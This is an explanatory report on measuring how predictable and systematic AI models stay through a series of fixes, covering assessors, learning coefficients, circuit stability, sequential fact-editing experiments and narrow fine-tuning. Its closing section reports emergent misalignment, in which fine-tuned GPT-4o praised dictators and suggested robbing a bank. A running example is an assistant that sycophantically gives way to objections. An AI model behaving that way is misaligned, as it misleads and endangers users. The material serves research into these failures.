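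An *assessor* is a model that learns from past test results to predict whether another model will get a given question right. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) describes earlier work in which a small language model learned to predict a larger one's success and caught nearly half of its failures. *PredictaBoard* (2025) scores models and assessors in pairs, both on questions like those the assessor trained on and on unfamiliar ones. The score on unfamiliar questions matters more after a fix, when users bring cases the developer did not foresee.

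Assessors predict whether a model will succeed at a task, which is less informative than predicting its answer. Their accuracy can also rise just because the model improves. If the model is right 95% of the time, an assessor that always predicts success is also right 95% of the time, yet it never catches a failure. Developers should therefore check whether an assessor gives a lower probability of success to the tasks the model fails than to those it gets right.

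A developer could run the old assessor on the new version to see how far existing expectations still hold, and train a new assessor on that version to see whether its failures still follow a pattern that a model can learn. A fix might make the old assessor useless while the new one predicts as accurately as the old one did before the fix, in which case users need to relearn how the assistant behaves but can do so. None of the studies covered here ran this comparison over a series of fixes.

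Sheng and Lu tried to predict the negative flips themselves. Among multiple-choice questions that the old version got right, the new version's low confidence was a good warning of a flip. It ranked a randomly chosen flip as riskier than a randomly chosen non-flip 82 to 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But developers usually don't know which of the old answers were right, and across all questions the figure fell to 59 to 63%. For code and harder mathematics, comparing the probabilities the two versions gave the same text often helped more. No signal worked best everywhere, and combining several rarely beat the best single one.

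### Errors where people expect them

Most users have no assessor and rely on their own sense of what is difficult. If a model fails mainly on hard questions, they know when to check its work. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Zhou and colleagues tested whether models make errors where people expect them. *General Scales* summarises their result as showing that people's predictions of AI systems' performance become less reliable as the systems become more capable.

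Newer models still tend to find harder what people find harder, but there are large exceptions in both directions. *The Shared Word* (2026) tests models on Dutch word puzzles and groups the puzzles by how many of three human judgments were correct. Accuracy generally rises with human agreement. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles on which all three human judgments were wrong, and the researchers inspected these puzzles without finding a single reason. Unexpected successes do no harm by themselves, but they make human difficulty a poorer guide to model performance. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) found the harmful exceptions, failures on tasks that people find easy, in a word-finding game. About 83% of people found "loll", while the models missed it 98% of the time.

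Users also cannot learn what a model finds difficult just by asking it. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports that models asked to rate the difficulty of tasks from a graduate economics exam could identify the very hardest ones, but their ratings of the other tasks had little relation to how well they did on them.

Another test is whether a model treats near-identical requests alike. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) compares ordinary accuracy with a stricter score that requires success on all ten of a set of similar prompts. On instructions about the number of words, GPT-5 fell from 96.0% to 88.0% under the stricter score, and Qwen3-32B fell from 83.1% to 40.0%. The stricter score is relevant to both predictability and systematicity, and it would detect a correction that works for one wording of a complaint but fails for the next. A low score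 doesn't always mean that the behaviour is irregular, though, because a model that fails all ten prompts is as regular as one that passes them all.

### Complexity inside the weights

Nobody can compute the description length of a large network exactly, so researchers look for substitute measures based on its weights. The most developed is the *local learning coefficient* ($\lambda$) from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many settings of the weights give the same function.

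The idea is to ask how precisely the weights have to be set. Take a trained model with weights $w^*$ and consider all nearby settings whose loss (the error that training minimises) is higher by less than a small tolerance $\varepsilon$. These settings fill some volume $V(\varepsilon)$, which shrinks as the tolerance gets tighter. For small $\varepsilon$,

$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\left(\log \tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)^{m-1},$$

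where $c$ is a constant and $m$ is a whole number that makes a small correction. The exponent $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient. A low value means that many nearby settings work almost as well, which the theory treats as a simpler solution.

A model with two weights shows this. If the loss is $a^2 + b^2$, both weights must be close to zero to keep the loss within a tolerance $\varepsilon$. The acceptable settings form a disc with area $\pi\varepsilon$, so $\lambda = 1$. If the loss is $(a+b)^2$, a rise in one weight can cancel a fall in the other. The acceptable settings form a strip whose width is proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, so $\lambda = \tfrac12$. Dividing $\varepsilon$ by 100 divides the disc's area by 100 and the strip's width by 10. A model with $d$ weights that all have to be exact has $\lambda = d/2$, and every direction in which the weights can change without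 raising the loss lowers $\lambda$.

Nobody can measure this volume directly in a large model. The usual estimate draws random settings near $w^*$, favouring those with low loss, and averages how much the loss rises:

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\left(\mathbb{E}[L(w)] - L(w^*)\right).$$

Here $n$ is the number of data points and $\beta$ controls how strongly the draws favour low loss. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) gives this formula and connects the coefficient with description length. Intuitively, a weight that can change without raising the loss much can be stored with fewer digits.

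Compression gives a second estimate. A developer can round the weights more and more coarsely until the model's loss rises by a set amount, then record the file size. That size is an upper limit on the length of the model's description, since a better compression method may exist. For a series of fixes, compressing only the difference between two versions can be badly misleading, because a rank-one edit takes very little space to store, however many answers it changes.

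*Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that the theory behind the local learning coefficient is exact for Bayesian learning, which weighs all possible settings of the weights, but not for the step-by-step training that developers use. The coefficient has mostly been used to follow the development of small networks, and its validation is preliminary. In larger models, the estimate becomes doubtful. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) found that under standard settings, the random draws of the weights used for the estimate moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions, so the draws no longer stayed near the trained model. When they kept the draws close enough to preserve the predictions, the result mostly reflected the method's starting assumptions.

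Ji and colleagues measured the curvature of the loss in each of the 144 components of Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion weights, at 154 checkpoints saved during its original training. They used a task in which the model must close nested brackets correctly. When a component's curvature changed, the effect of removing that component tended to change too. The correlation was 0.51, though much of it came from a trend that all the components shared. Curvature therefore gives some information about which components matter, but it is a noisy measure of any single component's importance.

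The coefficient also depends on the data used to compute the loss. Fifty corrections about medical advice could change it on medical conversations but leave it almost unchanged on general text. Even with the exact value, a developer could not predict how a model will respond to further training. The two-weight models in the previous section both have $\lambda = \tfrac12$, because in each case the acceptable settings form a strip along a curve. They also gave identical answers, but they responded very differently to the same training step.

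No published study appears to have tracked the local learning coefficient over successive fine-tuned versions of a model. Ji and colleagues' checkpoints come from a single training run, before any fixes. It is an open question whether the coefficient rises as exceptions accumulate or falls as fixes remove anomalies.

### Whether the mechanism stays the same

A model might also count as systematic if it uses one method for all cases of a task. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, turns this into a number. Instead of deciding which connections belong to a circuit, Sun scores every connection $e$ by how much the model's performance changes without it:

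$$c(e) = \mathbb{E}\left[L(M_{\{e\}}(x), y) - L(M(x), y)\right].$$

Here $M$ is the full model, $M_{\{e\}}$ is the model with connection $e$ disabled, and $L$ compares the output with the right answer $y$. Sun then divides the task into subtasks, calculates the connections' scores for each, and measures whether the same connections rank highly in both subtasks of a pair. A model is *circuit stable* if the average similarity stays above a chosen threshold for every division being considered.

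Sun tested Gemma-2-2B, a two-billion-weight model, on adding two numbers of one to eight digits each, which gives 64 subtasks. The model's circuits for these subtasks fell into roughly five groups. It used different circuits depending on whether the longer number came first or second, although the order doesn't change the sum, and its accuracy also differed, in some cases by more than 20%. Someone who knew the circuits would have had reason to expect the difference in accuracy, so comparing circuits bears on how well people can understand and predict a model, as well as on how systematic it is. However, the link between circuits and errors is only a correlation, and Sun compared subtasks within one model, not successive versions.

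A developer could compare the circuits behind the medical assistant's replies on fainting, chest pain and dosages. If the circuits became more alike over the fifty fixes, the assistant would seem to be acquiring a general method, whereas growing differences would suggest it was acquiring exceptions.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu et al., 2026) gives a reason to distrust such a comparison. The researchers extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a simple copying task, using common words for some circuits and rare words for others. The circuits contained different connections, but a circuit found with one group of words also worked on the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most word groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches with the same kind of words also produced different circuits. The researchers use the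 term *phantom specialization* for the false impression that the models handle rare words differently. Several sets of connections can do the same job, and the search method happens to keep one of them.

Their tests can detect a real difference. They trained small models to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another, and the same tests correctly found two mechanisms. The tests did not check for differences between positions in the text or between features inside a component, so they could have missed finer specialisation.

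The objection applies less directly to Sun's measure, which ranks all the connections without choosing which to keep. Sun's groups also differed in accuracy. But the objection applies fully to a developer who extracts one circuit before a fix and one after, sees little overlap and concludes that the model now works differently. The developer should first repeat the search on a single version to learn how much the result varies by chance, and then test whether the old circuit still performs the task in the new version.

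### What each measure requires

Some of these measures need only a model's answers, so anyone with access to a closed commercial model can use them, but others need the model's weights.

| Measure | Property it mainly tracks | Possible on a closed model? |
|---|---|---|
| Regression count | Predictability from the previous version | Yes |
| Reliability over similar prompts | Predictability and system | Yes |
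| Simulatability | Predictability, and understanding if explanations help | Yes |
| Assessor model | Predictability of success | Yes |
| Comparison of internal activations and full output probabilities | Predictability of regressions | No |
| Local learning coefficient, compressed size | System | No |
| Circuit stability | System and understanding | No |

Measuring an SAE's reconstruction error or the growth of the weights under repeated edits also requires access to the model's internals, which is why Sheng and Lu studied only open models. The company that owns a closed model can run every measure in the table.

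Nobody can query a model after its developer withdraws it, so an outsider has to test the old version or save its answers while it is still available. Outsiders also seldom know what the developer changed. Yu and colleagues could count the grades that GPT-5 Mini lost, but they could not trace the losses to a particular fix.

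## Experiments with long series of factual edits

Researchers who edit an open model know exactly what they changed and in what order. They can also make very long series of factual edits, and some experiments apply 10,000 to the same model, one at a time. Most of these experiments use *locate-then-edit* methods, such as ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, which pick a part of the model that seems to supply a fact and rewrite the weights there.

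### A layer as a lookup table

Locate-then-edit methods treat an MLP as a memory with two weight matrices in sequence. The first matrix turns the incoming activations into a vector called the *key*, $k$. The second, $W$, multiplies the key to produce the MLP's output, the *value* $v = Wk$. To change a fact, the editor changes $W$ so that it returns a different value for that fact's key.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, use the prompt "The president of the United States is" as an example. The editor first chooses which layers to change. It then runs the model on the prompt and records the key at the last token of the subject, "States", because editing works best there. Next it searches for a value that produces the new answer, adjusting $v$ step by step to make that answer as probable as possible. Finally, it looks for a change $\Delta$ to the original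 matrix $W_0$ that minimises

$$\lambda_1 \lVert (W_0+\Delta)K - V \rVert_F^2 + \lambda_2 \lVert (W_0+\Delta)K_0 - V_0 \rVert_F^2 .$$

The columns of $K$ and $V$ are the new keys and values, and those of $K_0$ and $V_0$ are keys and values that the model should keep. The first term penalises errors on the new facts, and the second penalises damage to the old ones. This is an ordinary least-squares problem with an exact solution:

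$$\Delta^* = \lambda_1 R K^\top \left(\lambda_1 K K^\top + \lambda_2 K_0 K_0^\top\right)^{-1}.$$

Here $R = V - W_0K$ contains the *residuals*, the differences between what the layer returns for the new keys and what it should return. The inverse matrix makes the change smaller in directions that many keys share.

The three methods weight the two terms differently. If $\lambda_1$ grows without limit, the layer must return the new values exactly, as in ROME. If $\lambda_2$ grows without limit, the editor may only change directions that the preserved keys don't use, as in AlphaEdit. MEMIT compromises between the two terms, and Liu and colleagues run it with $\lambda_1 = 1$ and $\lambda_2 = 15{,}000$.

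A small example shows how one edit disturbs another. Suppose $W$ is a single row of two numbers, starts at $(0, 0)$ and has no old facts to preserve. Edit A has the key $(1, 0)$ and should return 1. The smallest change that does this gives $W = (1, 0)$. Edit B has the key $(0.8, 0.6)$ and should return 2. The layer currently returns 0.8 for B's key, so the editor has to add 1.2. The smallest change that does this is $1.2 \times (0.8, 0.6) = (0.96, 0.72)$, which gives $W = (1.96, 0.72)$. Edit B is now correct, but the layer returns 1.96 for A instead of 1. The dot product of the two keys is 0.8, so 80% of B's correction was also added to A's output. If B's key were $(0, 1)$, the dot product would be 0 and edit B would not change A's output.

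Neither edit alone causes the failure, and one matrix can satisfy both. In batch editing, the editor receives A and B together and finds $W = (1, 2)$, which returns 1 for A and 2 for B. In sequential editing, each step starts from the matrix left by the previous step, and a careless editor has no record of the constraints from earlier edits.

### Collapse and inflated scores

The first tests of long series of edits damaged the models. *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) found that a single ROME edit could stop a model from writing coherent text. After one edit about Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter, GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, produced nonsense and scored close to chance on standard tasks. Part of the cause was that ROME computed its keys inconsistently, and later researchers used a repaired version. But nearly every method also ruined its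 model within dozens of sequential edits when the tests used only facts that had already caused trouble when edited singly.

Models tolerated more edits to ordinary facts, but still not many. *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reported that most methods left Llama 2's general abilities intact for fewer than 20 edits, while a few preserved them for hundreds or more. After 10,000 sequential edits with ROME, MEMIT or a related method called PMET, the models answered every input with an empty string or random characters, which the paper calls the *muting effect*. Larger models withstood ROME better, and models already trained to follow instructions declined more slowly.

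In *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) proposed a reason why a long series of edits might get harder to continue. It involves the edited matrix's *condition number*, which is the largest factor by which the matrix stretches a vector divided by the smallest, $\kappa = \sigma_{\max}/\sigma_{\min}$. They proved that a high condition number raises the upper limit on how much a given change can disturb the links between stored keys and values. In an edited Llama 2 model, the condition number rose rapidly with the number of edits, because the largest stretch kept growing while the smallest barely changed. The 201st edit could therefore do more harm than the first, even if it were no larger. The proof gives only an upper limit, so the actual damage may be smaller.

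Meanwhile, papers on new editing methods reported success rates of about 96% for single edits. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, checked these figures by editing models to correct answers they had got wrong. Their benchmark, QAEdit, has 19,249 questions from three established question sets. Across six methods, only 38.5% of the edited answers from a Llama 2 chat model were correct.

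Most of the gap came from how earlier studies tested the models. They used the same prompt for editing and testing. They also supplied the correct answer word by word as the model produced its own (a practice called teacher forcing), so an early mistake could not affect the rest. They cut the reply off at the length of the right answer and gave partial credit for matching words. The cut-off hid errors that came after the right answer. For example, one edited model correctly named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first winner of the physics Nobel Prize, then repeated his name over and over. With the other conditions held fixed, letting replies run until the model ended them reduced ROME's success on Llama 3 from 78.3% to 55.6%, and that of WISE, a method with a separate memory, from 48.2% to 10.8%.

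Editing worked much less well when edits were made in sequence. After 1,000 edits, the average success rate across all methods and three models was about 9%. Models edited with ROME and MEMIT answered at most 0.2% of the edited questions correctly, while a form of fine-tuning did best, at 40.5%. In a smaller experiment, the researchers used MEMIT to make 100 edits in five batches of 20 and retested every earlier batch after each new one. The first batch worked well initially, but its success rate dropped sharply as later batches were added, and new edits also became less effective. A developer who tested each fix only when it was made would miss the decline in earlier edits.

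### Sequential edits that match a batch

Liu and colleagues show that much of this decline is avoidable. They derive a method that adds edits one at a time but, after every step, gives the same weights as computing all the edits so far together. They compare it with two older approaches.

A *history-agnostic* editor ignores previous edits, as in the example with A and B. A *history-regularised* editor adds the keys of all previous edits to the matrix it inverts, so it makes smaller changes in directions that earlier edits use. The new *batch-equivalent* editor does this too, but it also subtracts whatever the earlier edits already contribute at the new key. With $\lambda_1 = 1$, its update is

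$$\Delta_t = \Delta_{t-1} + (r_t - \Delta_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^\top A_t^{-1},$$

where $r_t$ is the new edit's residual measured against the original weights, and $A_t$ combines the preserved keys with those of all $t$ edits. Without the term $\Delta_{t-1}k_t$, this is the history-regularised update.

The difference determines how large the weights can become. Liu and colleagues prove upper limits on the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries) of the edited matrix.

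| Editor | Most that $t$ edits can add to the norm |
|---|---|
| History-agnostic | $\dfrac{C_r}{2\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}}}\,t$ |
| History-regularised | $\dfrac{C_r C_k}{\alpha}(1+\log t)$ |
| Batch-equivalent | $\dfrac{C_r C_k}{\alpha}$ |

$C_k$ and $C_r$ are the maximum lengths of a key and a residual. $\lambda_{\min}$ and $\alpha$ describe how well the keys cover the directions available to them.

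A layer with a single weight illustrates the worst case. Suppose every key and every residual is 1, and the preserved knowledge is given a weight of 1. The history-agnostic editor adds $\tfrac12$ at every step, so the layer's weight grows by 5,000 over 10,000 edits. The history-regularised editor adds $\tfrac{1}{t+1}$ at step $t$, which comes to about 8.8 over the same edits. The batch-equivalent editor in effect averages the requests instead of adding them up as the other two do. It accounts for earlier edits having already supplied most of the correction, so its total after $t$ edits is $t/(t+1)$, which never reaches 1.

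The proof assumes that keys and residuals never exceed their maximum lengths, and that the keys together cover every direction reasonably well. In Llama 3, each key has 14,336 numbers, so 10,000 edits cannot cover every direction, and the preserved keys have to cover the rest. Liu and colleagues saw weights explode shortly before a model collapsed, faster than the logarithmic limit would suggest. They explain that keys and residuals grow along with the weights at that stage, so the limit for older editors no longer holds. The batch-equivalent editor computes its keys and residuals from the original weights, so their lengths stay the same throughout.

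The editing methods ranked in the same order in experiments on four models of up to eight billion weights. After 6,000 sequential edits to Llama 3 from the CounterFact benchmark, the batch-equivalent version of MEMIT still succeeded on 96.4% of the edits. A rival method that takes earlier edits into account reached 64.6%, and five others scored zero. Liu and colleagues also found that condition-number limits and similar after-the-fact restraints delayed collapse by only a few hundred edits.

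Their most detailed figures are for Qwen3-8B, edited one CounterFact fact at a time. All the scores are percentages.

| Edits | Success | Generality | Locality | MMLU (general knowledge) | SST (sentiment) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 98.8 | 54.4 | 11.3 | 72.5 | 83.0 |
| 5,000 | 95.7 | 51.6 | 9.9 | 72.5 | 84.0 |
| 10,000 | 91.3 | 49.0 | 8.8 | 70.5 | 81.5 |

Success and generality fell slowly, and scores on the general benchmarks hardly changed. Every benchmark score is a multiple of half a point, which suggests about 200 questions per test, so the two-point fall on MMLU may amount to four questions. Generality was mediocre from the start, and after 1,000 edits nearly half the rewordings of an edited prompt failed to produce the new answer. On ZsRE, another set of facts, generality was much higher and fell from 89.1% to 84.5%. Generality thus depends heavily on the facts and on how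 a benchmark rewords them.

The weights also changed. The norm in the first edited layer rose by about a quarter, from 170 after 1,000 edits to 212 after 10,000. The increase per thousand edits fell from 7 to 3, which is consistent with the norm approaching a limit.

Liu and colleagues also measured the 91.3% under laboratory conditions, counting an edit as successful if the model gave the target answer the highest probability. They didn't check whether the model writes the answer in a free reply and then stops, and the *Mirage* experiments showed that this can make a large difference.

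### A model that does not depend on the order of its fixes

Besides helping with stability, batch equivalence means that the order of the developer's edits doesn't affect the final weights, so anyone can describe the edited layers as the original weights plus a set of corrections. With ordinary sequential editing, making the same fifty corrections in another order would produce a different model, and only someone with the full edit history could reconstruct it.

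The method stores two running sums, $A$ and $B$, and computes the weights as $W_0 + BA^{-1}$. Each edit adds one term to each sum. A developer who has logged an edit's key and residual can in principle subtract those two terms and recompute the weights as if the edit had never happened. Liu and colleagues do not test such removals.

The exact match holds only under certain conditions, and rounding errors can break it. These errors build up in a fast version of the algorithm, which updates the inverse matrix and the weights from their previous values. With this version, success on Qwen3-8B after 10,000 edits was 81.2% instead of 91.3%. Computing the weights from the original matrix at every step removed the discrepancy. The reported time of nine hours for 10,000 edits, compared with 15 to 28 hours for older methods, is for the fast version.

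The sequential method also matches the batch result only if each layer has its own independent objective. Standard MEMIT spreads one correction over several layers, so changing an early layer alters the keys that later layers receive. In this setting, the sequential method's results differed from the batch result, and it sometimes did better. When it recomputed the target values on the current model, it reached 93.8% success on CounterFact, compared with 92.1% for the batch.

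Another difficulty is that later fixes in a real series often replace earlier ones. Suppose a developer sets an answer to the value 1 and six months later changes it to 3. An editor that gives both requests equal weight will settle near 2, because it minimises $(w-1)^2 + (w-3)^2$. Independence from order, which helps when all the corrections should hold together, is a disadvantage here, so the developer has to delete the outdated request first.

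### What the locality score leaves out

The definition of locality suggests that the score of 8.8% should not be taken literally. A literal reading would mean that the edits changed more than nine in ten answers to unrelated questions while leaving general knowledge intact, as the MMLU score of 70.5% indicates.

Liu and colleagues calculate locality as the share of unrelated prompts for which the "original" answer is still the model's top choice. They report no score for Qwen3-8B before editing, but Llama 3 scores 21.6% with both SERAC and GRACE, which store edits separately and leave the model's weights unchanged. SERAC failed to apply a single edit in this test, so its score is effectively that of the untouched model. If "original" meant the model's own earlier answer, an untouched model would score 100%. The benchmark therefore probably supplies the expected answers, and Llama 3 gives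 only about a fifth of them as its top choice even without edits.

By that standard, Llama 3 lost little. After 10,000 edits with the batch-equivalent version of AlphaEdit, its locality was 20.8%, less than a percentage point below the unedited model's. Qwen3-8B's low scores may also reflect a low starting point, but they fell from 11.3% after 1,000 edits to 8.8%, a loss of more than a fifth of the answers it had still got right.

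If the unedited model gives the expected answer to only a fifth of the prompts, the edits could change all its other answers without lowering the locality score. Those changes matter as much for predictability as the ones that lower the score. The *Mirage* experiments found a locality of 100% for GRACE, which suggests that they compared each model's answers with its own answers before editing. Two papers can therefore use "locality" for different quantities.

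A model can get a perfect score on a locality test and still be badly damaged. In the 2024 collapse experiments, Yang and colleagues made a single edit to GPT-2 XL that changed the maker of an Apple product called Motion to Microsoft. The edited model passed its locality test, but its accuracy on a test of physical common sense was 54.6%, barely above guessing, and it had become extremely bad at predicting ordinary text. Another edit, which moved Vanderbilt University from Nashville to Toronto, failed the locality test completely but left the model with 70.8% on the same common-sense test. Yang and colleagues recommend monitoring *perplexity*, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, because it closely tracked performance on other tasks. Perplexity is useful for detecting collapse but poor at detecting a handful of altered facts.

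General benchmark scores can stay level while a model's answers about individual facts change. A regression count that includes prompts close to the edited facts would help a developer detect these changes.

### Implied facts and the place of knowledge

A locality test checks that unrelated answers stay the same after an edit, but related answers often need to change. If the medical assistant learns a new maximum dose for a painkiller, it should also change its answer to "Can I take eight of these in a day?" Cohen and colleagues, whose work Ma and colleagues cite, call these related changes the *ripple effects* of an edit.

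Locate-then-edit offers no particular reason to expect an edit to carry over to the facts it implies. One QAEdit question is whom the photographer Grete Stern married, and the answer is Horacio Coppola. An editor attaches this answer to a key for "Stern". The question of whom Coppola married produces a key for "Coppola", which the edit did not target. The edited model may then name Coppola as Stern's husband but name someone else, or nobody, as Coppola's wife. A person would find such a model hard to predict, because they could not infer one answer from the other as usual.

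Liu and colleagues acknowledge that methods that change weights, including their own, often achieve only "superficial editing", in which the output changes but the model does not absorb the new fact well enough to reason with it. Separate edits about the same subject can also interfere with or overwrite each other, since the subject largely determines the key. In terms of description length, an edit without its ripple effects on related facts is an exception. Ten thousand successful edits of this kind would each add an accurate entry that does not fit with the rest of the model's knowledge.

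Researchers also dispute whether an editor needs to locate a fact before changing it. Hase and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that the layer where causal tracing places a fact is almost no help in predicting which layer is best to edit. Liu and colleagues edit layers 4 to 8 of Qwen3-8B for every fact without tracing each one, and cite evidence that edits to later layers can work better. By contrast, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models*, believe that different facts reside in different layers, and choose the layer for each edit by how strongly it responds to the fact.

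If a fact can be changed in a layer that did not supply it, a record of fifty edited layers shows how the developer changed the answers, but not where the model stored the original knowledge or whether the old answers are still present elsewhere.

Xu and colleagues edit a model by multiplying a weight matrix by an *orthogonal* matrix, which rotates or reflects vectors without changing their length, whereas other editors add a correction to the weights. The norm and condition number of the weight matrix therefore stay the same, no matter how many edits follow. The researchers report 12.08% better editing than existing methods and the retention of 95.73% of general abilities. However, reversing the sign of every weight in the matrix would also leave the norm and condition number unchanged, even though it would reverse everything the layer returns. So while growth in these measures is a warning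 sign, stable values don't guarantee that the model still behaves well.

### Edits kept in a list

Storing edits in a separate memory avoids accumulating changes to the model's weights. GRACE, for example, keeps a list of keys and values. While the model runs, it compares the model's activations with the stored keys, and if one matches, it replaces the activations with that key's value. A developer can see which entry was responsible for a reply and delete that entry without affecting the others.

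The cost is generality. Liu and colleagues compared several separate-storage methods on Llama 3 after 10,000 CounterFact edits.

| Method | Where the edits are | Success | Generality | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | List of keys and values | 100.0 | 13.8 | 21.6 |
| IKE | Examples in the prompt | 100.0 | 51.2 | 21.1 |
| WISE | Trained side module | 97.2 | 22.5 | 15.8 |
| MEMOIR | Sparse extra memory | 78.1 | 40.2 | 21.5 |
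| AlphaEdit, batch-equivalent | Model weights | 92.5 | 71.4 | 20.8 |

With GRACE, the model answered every edited prompt correctly but fewer than one in seven rewordings of those prompts. Editing the weights gave the best generality by a wide margin, with almost no loss of locality. IKE, which puts demonstrations of the new facts before the user's question, was the best of the methods that don't change the weights, but it took four times as long per edit as the AlphaEdit version. It also relies on the model's ability to learn from examples, and its success rate on GPT-2 XL was only 61.0%.

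GRACE did even worse under realistic conditions. Yang and colleagues report that after 1,000 edits it answered only about 2% of the edited questions correctly. GRACE matches inputs so narrowly that an ordinary instruction placed before the question can prevent a match. In their tests of single edits to Llama 3, adding such an instruction reduced GRACE's score from 99.8% to 41.2%, even with teacher forcing, while ROME's fell only from 98.5% to 93.0%.

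GRACE comes close to the phone book described earlier, but its list makes the edited model easy to predict in one respect, because a prompt that matches no entry gets the original model's answer. However, a user who can't see the list has no way to tell which wordings will trigger the correction.

### From facts to behaviours

These experiments apply fairly directly to the medical assistant's dosage error, which is a factual fault. The assistant's habit of giving way when a user objects is different, because it has no subject whose last token could supply a key and no single answer that could serve as the target value. The habit depends on the course of a conversation, and the right response to an objection varies because the user is sometimes right. Locate-then-edit in its present form could correct fifty doses, but it isn't clear what it would edit to change this habit.

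The choice of facts also limits what these experiments can show. CounterFact edits replace true statements with false ones, such as that Vanderbilt University is in Toronto. Each successful edit contradicts other things the model has learned, so a long series necessarily adds exceptions. Such experiments can measure how many exceptions can be added before a model breaks down, but they cannot test the hope that fixes remove anomalies, because there were no anomalies to remove. QAEdit is closer to a developer's situation because it corrects real errors, but the researchers scored each answer separately and did not check whether the corrected models had become more consistent.

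Factual edits can still affect behaviour. Li and colleagues tested edited models on truthfulness and on recognising toxic text, and found that safety could decline after only dozens of edits, even in models trained to follow instructions. The results were mixed, and with many methods the scores improved at 100 edits. None of the edits concerned safety, so a developer who checked only the edited facts would have missed any decline. Fine-tuning on narrow data, which aims to change behaviour directly, usually alters many more weights than these edits do.

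## Experiments with narrow fine-tuning

A developer can correct the medical assistant's habit of giving way by fine-tuning it on examples in which it stands by sound advice, without finding the habit in the weights. But the model may learn something other than the intended behaviour from these examples, or something in addition to it. For a series of fixes, it therefore matters how far each change spread beyond its target and whether researchers could explain it afterwards.

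### Wrappers and stronger circuits

Early experiments suggested that fine-tuning changes little inside a model. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) trained small models on artificial tasks, so they knew which abilities each model had. In the main task, a model learned to count how often a given letter occurs in a string. The researchers then fine-tuned it to count only the letter b. Some of the new training strings contained exactly one more b than a. For these strings, the model could get the right answer by counting the b's, or by counting the a's as before and adding one.

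Models that had seldom counted b's in their original training took the shortcut and failed on strings where the pattern didn't hold. They still had their old skill of counting a's, and a probe could read the number of a's from their activations. Removing between 5 and 15 neurons made the models count a's well again and perform worse at the new task. Jain and colleagues call such a thin addition to a model's existing skills a *wrapper*. The wrapper was clearest when fine-tuning used small steps, which is common in practice.

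The rule "count the a's and add one" is easy to understand, but it gives wrong answers on most strings. A fix to the medical assistant could fail in the same way. If every example of standing firm also mentioned a hospital, the assistant might learn to insist on any advice that mentions one.

The researchers repeated the test on models that write short children's stories, which they fine-tuned to stop using plot twists. After one version of this training, 12% of the stories still had a twist. Thirty steps of training on stories with twists then raised the share to 56%. A control model whose original training data contained no twists also started at 12%, but reached only 31% after thirty steps. The samples may have been very small, since nearly all the percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, but every other version of the experiment also produced a higher share of twists than the control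 after thirty steps.

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) gave the language model Llama-7B prompts that listed the contents of seven boxes and then asked what was in one of them. The original model answered 66% correctly, and two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic answered 82% correctly. In the original model, they found a circuit of 72 attention heads that matched the whole model's accuracy by itself. They then tested the same 72 heads in the arithmetic models, replacing the output of every other head with its average. There the circuit answered 72 to 73% correctly, more than the whole original model.

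Fine-tuning had thus improved an existing mechanism and added to it. A fresh search in the arithmetic models found circuits of 175 heads that roughly included the original 72. Someone with only the old diagram would understand most of the new behaviour but miss the additions. Some of the growth may come from the search method, since Bayat Makou and colleagues found that repeated searches can return different circuits.

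Later work has kept the finding that fine-tuning draws mostly on what a model already has, but revised the reassuring conclusion that a small internal change has a small effect.

### Broad effects of narrow lessons

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests with answers that contained security vulnerabilities. The resulting model sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when people asked it about things other than code, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions and in 6% on a set of 48 questions they had fixed in advance. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment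 and at least 50 for coherence, which excluded nonsense.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the effect did not appear when the training answers contained secure code, or when the requests presented the insecure code as educational. This suggests that the model learned from both the code and the apparent intention behind it. But Nadaf did not reproduce the contrast between insecure and educational code. In a Qwen model with 14 billion weights, training on insecure code produced 1.8 to 5.2% misaligned answers, and training on educational code produced 4.5 to 8.0%.

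Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found the effect in many other subjects in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and gave every question a correct, an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong answer. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on any set of wrong answers made it broadly misaligned, and the subtly wrong answers made it slightly more misaligned than the obviously wrong ones. After training on bad car maintenance advice, the model suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. Rewarding a reasoning model for wrong answers had similar effects.

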